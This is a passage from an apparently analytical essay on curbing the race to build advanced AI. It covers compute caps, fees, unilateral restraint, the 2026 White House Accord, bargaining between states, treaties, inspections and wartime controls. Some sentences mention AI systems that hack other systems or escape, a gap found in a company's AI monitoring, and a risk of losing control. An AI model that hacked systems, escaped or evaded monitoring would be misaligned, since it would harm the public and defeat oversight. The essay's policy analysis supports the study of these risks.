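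A limit avoids this error, but someone still has to set its level. In Gan's model, limiting every developer to spending 5% of its computing power on capability leaves a 40% risk. If voters would tolerate at most a year's delay, the best common limit is 7.7%, which leaves a 47% risk. A limit also treats careful and careless developers alike, whereas a tax based on danger would reward the careful ones.

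*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes a charge that developers would want to pay. An intermediary would arrange for laboratories to share computing power and data, and would take a fee equal to the cost of the extra catastrophe risk created by their faster progress. A laboratory that cheated would lose access to later deals. This could work if the benefits of sharing are greater than the fee. But a fee that counted the losses of everyone outside the industry might be far too high for any laboratory to join, and no payment collected in advance can make up for extinction.

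### Slowing down alone

A developer could also limit itself. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are fairly hopeful about this. In their model, if one firm can convince its rivals that it will go more slowly and carefully, they slow down too, and every firm may end up better off.

Gan is less hopeful about what one developer can achieve alone. A developer that slows to the common rule's pace on its own achieves 27% of what the rule would achieve if all three developers followed it. With milder restraint, the share is only slightly higher, at about 30%. If one developer cuts its capability research from 50% of its computing power to 10%, the risk falls from 75% to 68%, compared with 52% if all three do so.

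The two models give different predictions of how rivals respond, and in Gan's model the response depends on the size of the prize. When one of three equal developers slows down slightly, its rivals also slow down if the prize is worth more than three times the business that each developer keeps regardless of who wins. If the prize is worth less than that, they speed up. Gan assumed it is worth exactly three times as much, in which case rivals don't change their speed. So it's unclear from the evidence whether other companies would slow down if a single company did.

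Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that AI developers may support common rules because the rules relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up. A company can therefore sincerely ask to be regulated while refusing to stop before its competitors do.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the one-page accord as voluntary.

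The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord, in which each company promises internal controls to monitor its models in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity and to stop them from hacking into other systems. Each company also promises an internal team to check the controls, an independent auditor, and a board committee to oversee the results. The companies will meet to agree on standards, and they grant that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

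*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the Accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The Accord does not name a common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so a company could look for a lenient auditor. It also sets no penalties and does not limit how fast anyone develops AI.

Gan applied the model of three developers to the Accord and concluded that it would not slow the race, because each developer would gain as much from speed as before. Audits could still reduce the danger by making developers do more safety work. If all three raised the share of their computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%, the risk would fall from 75% to about 54%. Safer systems make speed less dangerous, so the developers would also raise capability research from 50% to 75%, which cancels part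 of the benefit. With the same share for safety under a common rule, the risk would be about 4%.

This criticism of what the Accord leaves out is fair, but it may undervalue the audits. Gan's model doesn't measure how well the audits would work, and outsiders have already found a weakness in OpenAI's monitoring that the company had missed. A limit on speed would also need auditors who could see how much computing power each company was using, and the Accord could help them get access to the companies.

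The Accord has so far produced deadlines but no results. On 3 December, administration officials met the companies to discuss how to carry it out. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum standards for their controls, and they will aim to have board committees review their compliance.

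Law may follow, but the government has been moving away from it. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says that in June the president ordered a voluntary system for officials to examine advanced models before release, and describes the Accord as a step away from government review and towards self-policing. A new interagency group, the Super Intelligence Force, is due to report on the risks and opportunities of AI by about the start of February.

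A stronger agreement among the companies could run into competition law, which normally forbids rivals to agree to hold back their products. Gan notes that the Justice Department judges joint work on standards case by case, weighing benefits against harm to competition. An agreement to limit the pace of research would not fix prices, but it would still make customers wait longer for better models. Congress could settle the question by writing the limit into law.

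### Bargaining between states

Governments cannot tax each other, but Ronald Coase's *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) offers an alternative to taxes. If the people affected can bargain freely and enforce the result, they will agree to stop any activity that harms the victims more than it benefits those doing it, and the law will determine only who pays whom.

In the ten-state example, the second racer gains 0.09 by joining, while the other nine states lose a total of about 8.20, including the first racer's lost prize. If those nine each paid the second racer 0.02 to stay out, it would receive 0.18 and everyone would be better off.

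Bargaining gets harder as the number of victims grows. Suppose 1,000 people live in the farmer's village, and each faces an expected loss of $100 from the fire. They could stop it by paying $3 each, since the farmer expects to gain only $2,950 from burning. But one person's $3 will almost never determine whether the farmer burns, so everyone is tempted to let the neighbours pay. The victims of an AI catastrophe would include billions of people who aren't part of the negotiations and future generations who can't make an offer.

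Paying for restraint also rewards threats. Once nine states have paid the second racer to stay out, a third racer can announce its own AI programme and ask for the same payment. Nobody can enforce the deal if the second racer takes the money and builds AI in secret.

### Treaties that enforce themselves

No court can force a state to keep a treaty, so each member must gain by staying in. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), Scott Barrett found that treaties that meet this condition tend to attract few members when cooperation would achieve the most.

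For example, suppose that each of ten states loses 2.5 by holding back, but its restraint gives every state, including itself, a benefit of 1. If all ten hold back, each gains 7.5. A treaty with three members is stable, because each member gains 0.5, and if one left, the other two would have no reason to continue. A fourth state would gain only 1.5 by joining, but gains 3 by staying outside. The treaty therefore stops at three members, and the seven outsiders do better than the members.

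Penalties can change this. If outsiders lost access to something worth more than 1.5 to them, all ten would join. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, restricted trade in those chemicals with countries outside the treaty. An AI treaty could deny advanced chips to outsiders, since few companies can make them. That would put pressure on smaller states, but less on a rival that already had plenty of chips or could make its own.

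A leading state could also share some of its technology with a laggard that agrees to leave the race. Jensen and colleagues describe earlier work by Stafford and Trager on such a deal, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The leader has a reason to share only if the two are not too close in capability.

Agreement is easier if the states are in a stag hunt, where each prefers to hold back as long as the others do, than if they are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by racing whatever the others do. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) goes further and argues that racing is not in a state's own interest, partly because it makes rivals more likely to race. If that is right, the main task of a treaty is to correct states' mistaken belief that racing benefits them.

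### Checking for cheats

Inspections must be more reliable when states believe the technology is less dangerous. In the game with payoffs of 1, −1 and −9, suppose a state that cheats wins unless inspectors catch it, in which case the other state builds too. When the risk of catastrophe is 5%, cheating is worth 0.50 if it goes unnoticed and −0.45 if it is caught, so inspectors must catch more than 53% of cheating to give it a negative expected payoff. When the risk is only 1%, they must catch more than 91%, because the race that follows detection is less dangerous for the cheating state. In either case, they must catch it early enough for the other state to respond.

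Inspectors could look for large data centres, which need specialised chips and a lot of electricity. Tan suggests monitoring the chips and having outsiders audit safety. Both get harder if researchers learn to train powerful systems with less computing power, because a state could then hide the work in a smaller building. Tan would combine inspections with a shared prize, because proof that a rival is about to win may provoke a last-minute sprint.

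The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI, but not to limit its development. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026, the US government announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, with another exchange due by November, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The channel could keep one side from mistaking an escaped AI system for a deliberate attack, but neither side would learn from it how close the other is to building a dangerous system.

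Rendall and colleagues warn that a race would make it much harder for the two countries to cooperate on safety research. They also think fear of falling behind could lead officials to tolerate a 10% or higher risk of losing control. That is a reason to negotiate before either government believes it is close to winning.

Tan doubts that even a serious accident would change much, because in the basic model the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect when players deploy. An accident would help only if it led governments to impose liability or share the prize. The break-ins of 2026 are a partial test of this. Within about three months they led to pauses, audits and a channel for talks, but none of these has yet changed what the winner of the race would get.

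### What would survive a war

Most of these remedies depend on institutions that war weakens. A government won't tax its own weapons, and it usually can't be sued for using them. It may also protect its suppliers. A 1958 US law lets the armed forces promise contractors that the government will cover losses from unusually dangerous work, which gives them much less reason to worry about damages. Private insurers commonly exclude losses caused by war.

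Treaties that rely on inspectors would also be hard to make work, since no army wants the enemy's inspectors in its data centres. Restraint can still last if each side can see a violation and answer it in kind. The main armies in Europe had large stocks of poison gas in the Second World War but did not use it against each other on the battlefield, partly because each feared retaliation. Such restraint would be harder to achieve with AI, because a state may not be able to tell whether a person or a machine chose a target.

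The wartime equivalent of sharing the prize is a peace the losing side can tolerate. In the earlier example, a country that valued defeat at −9 would accept a 75% risk of catastrophe to improve its chance of winning. If the enemy offered terms that made defeat only as bad as −3, the country would accept no more than about 16%. The winning side may find such terms hard to offer, but they help prevent a catastrophe in which it would also die.

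Controls that require little sacrifice and no agreement with rivals are the most likely to last. Kennedy could order locks for nuclear weapons without asking the Soviet Union, and a government could likewise install a reliable way to shut down its military AI systems. It would have to do so before a war, while it still had time to test the shutdown.
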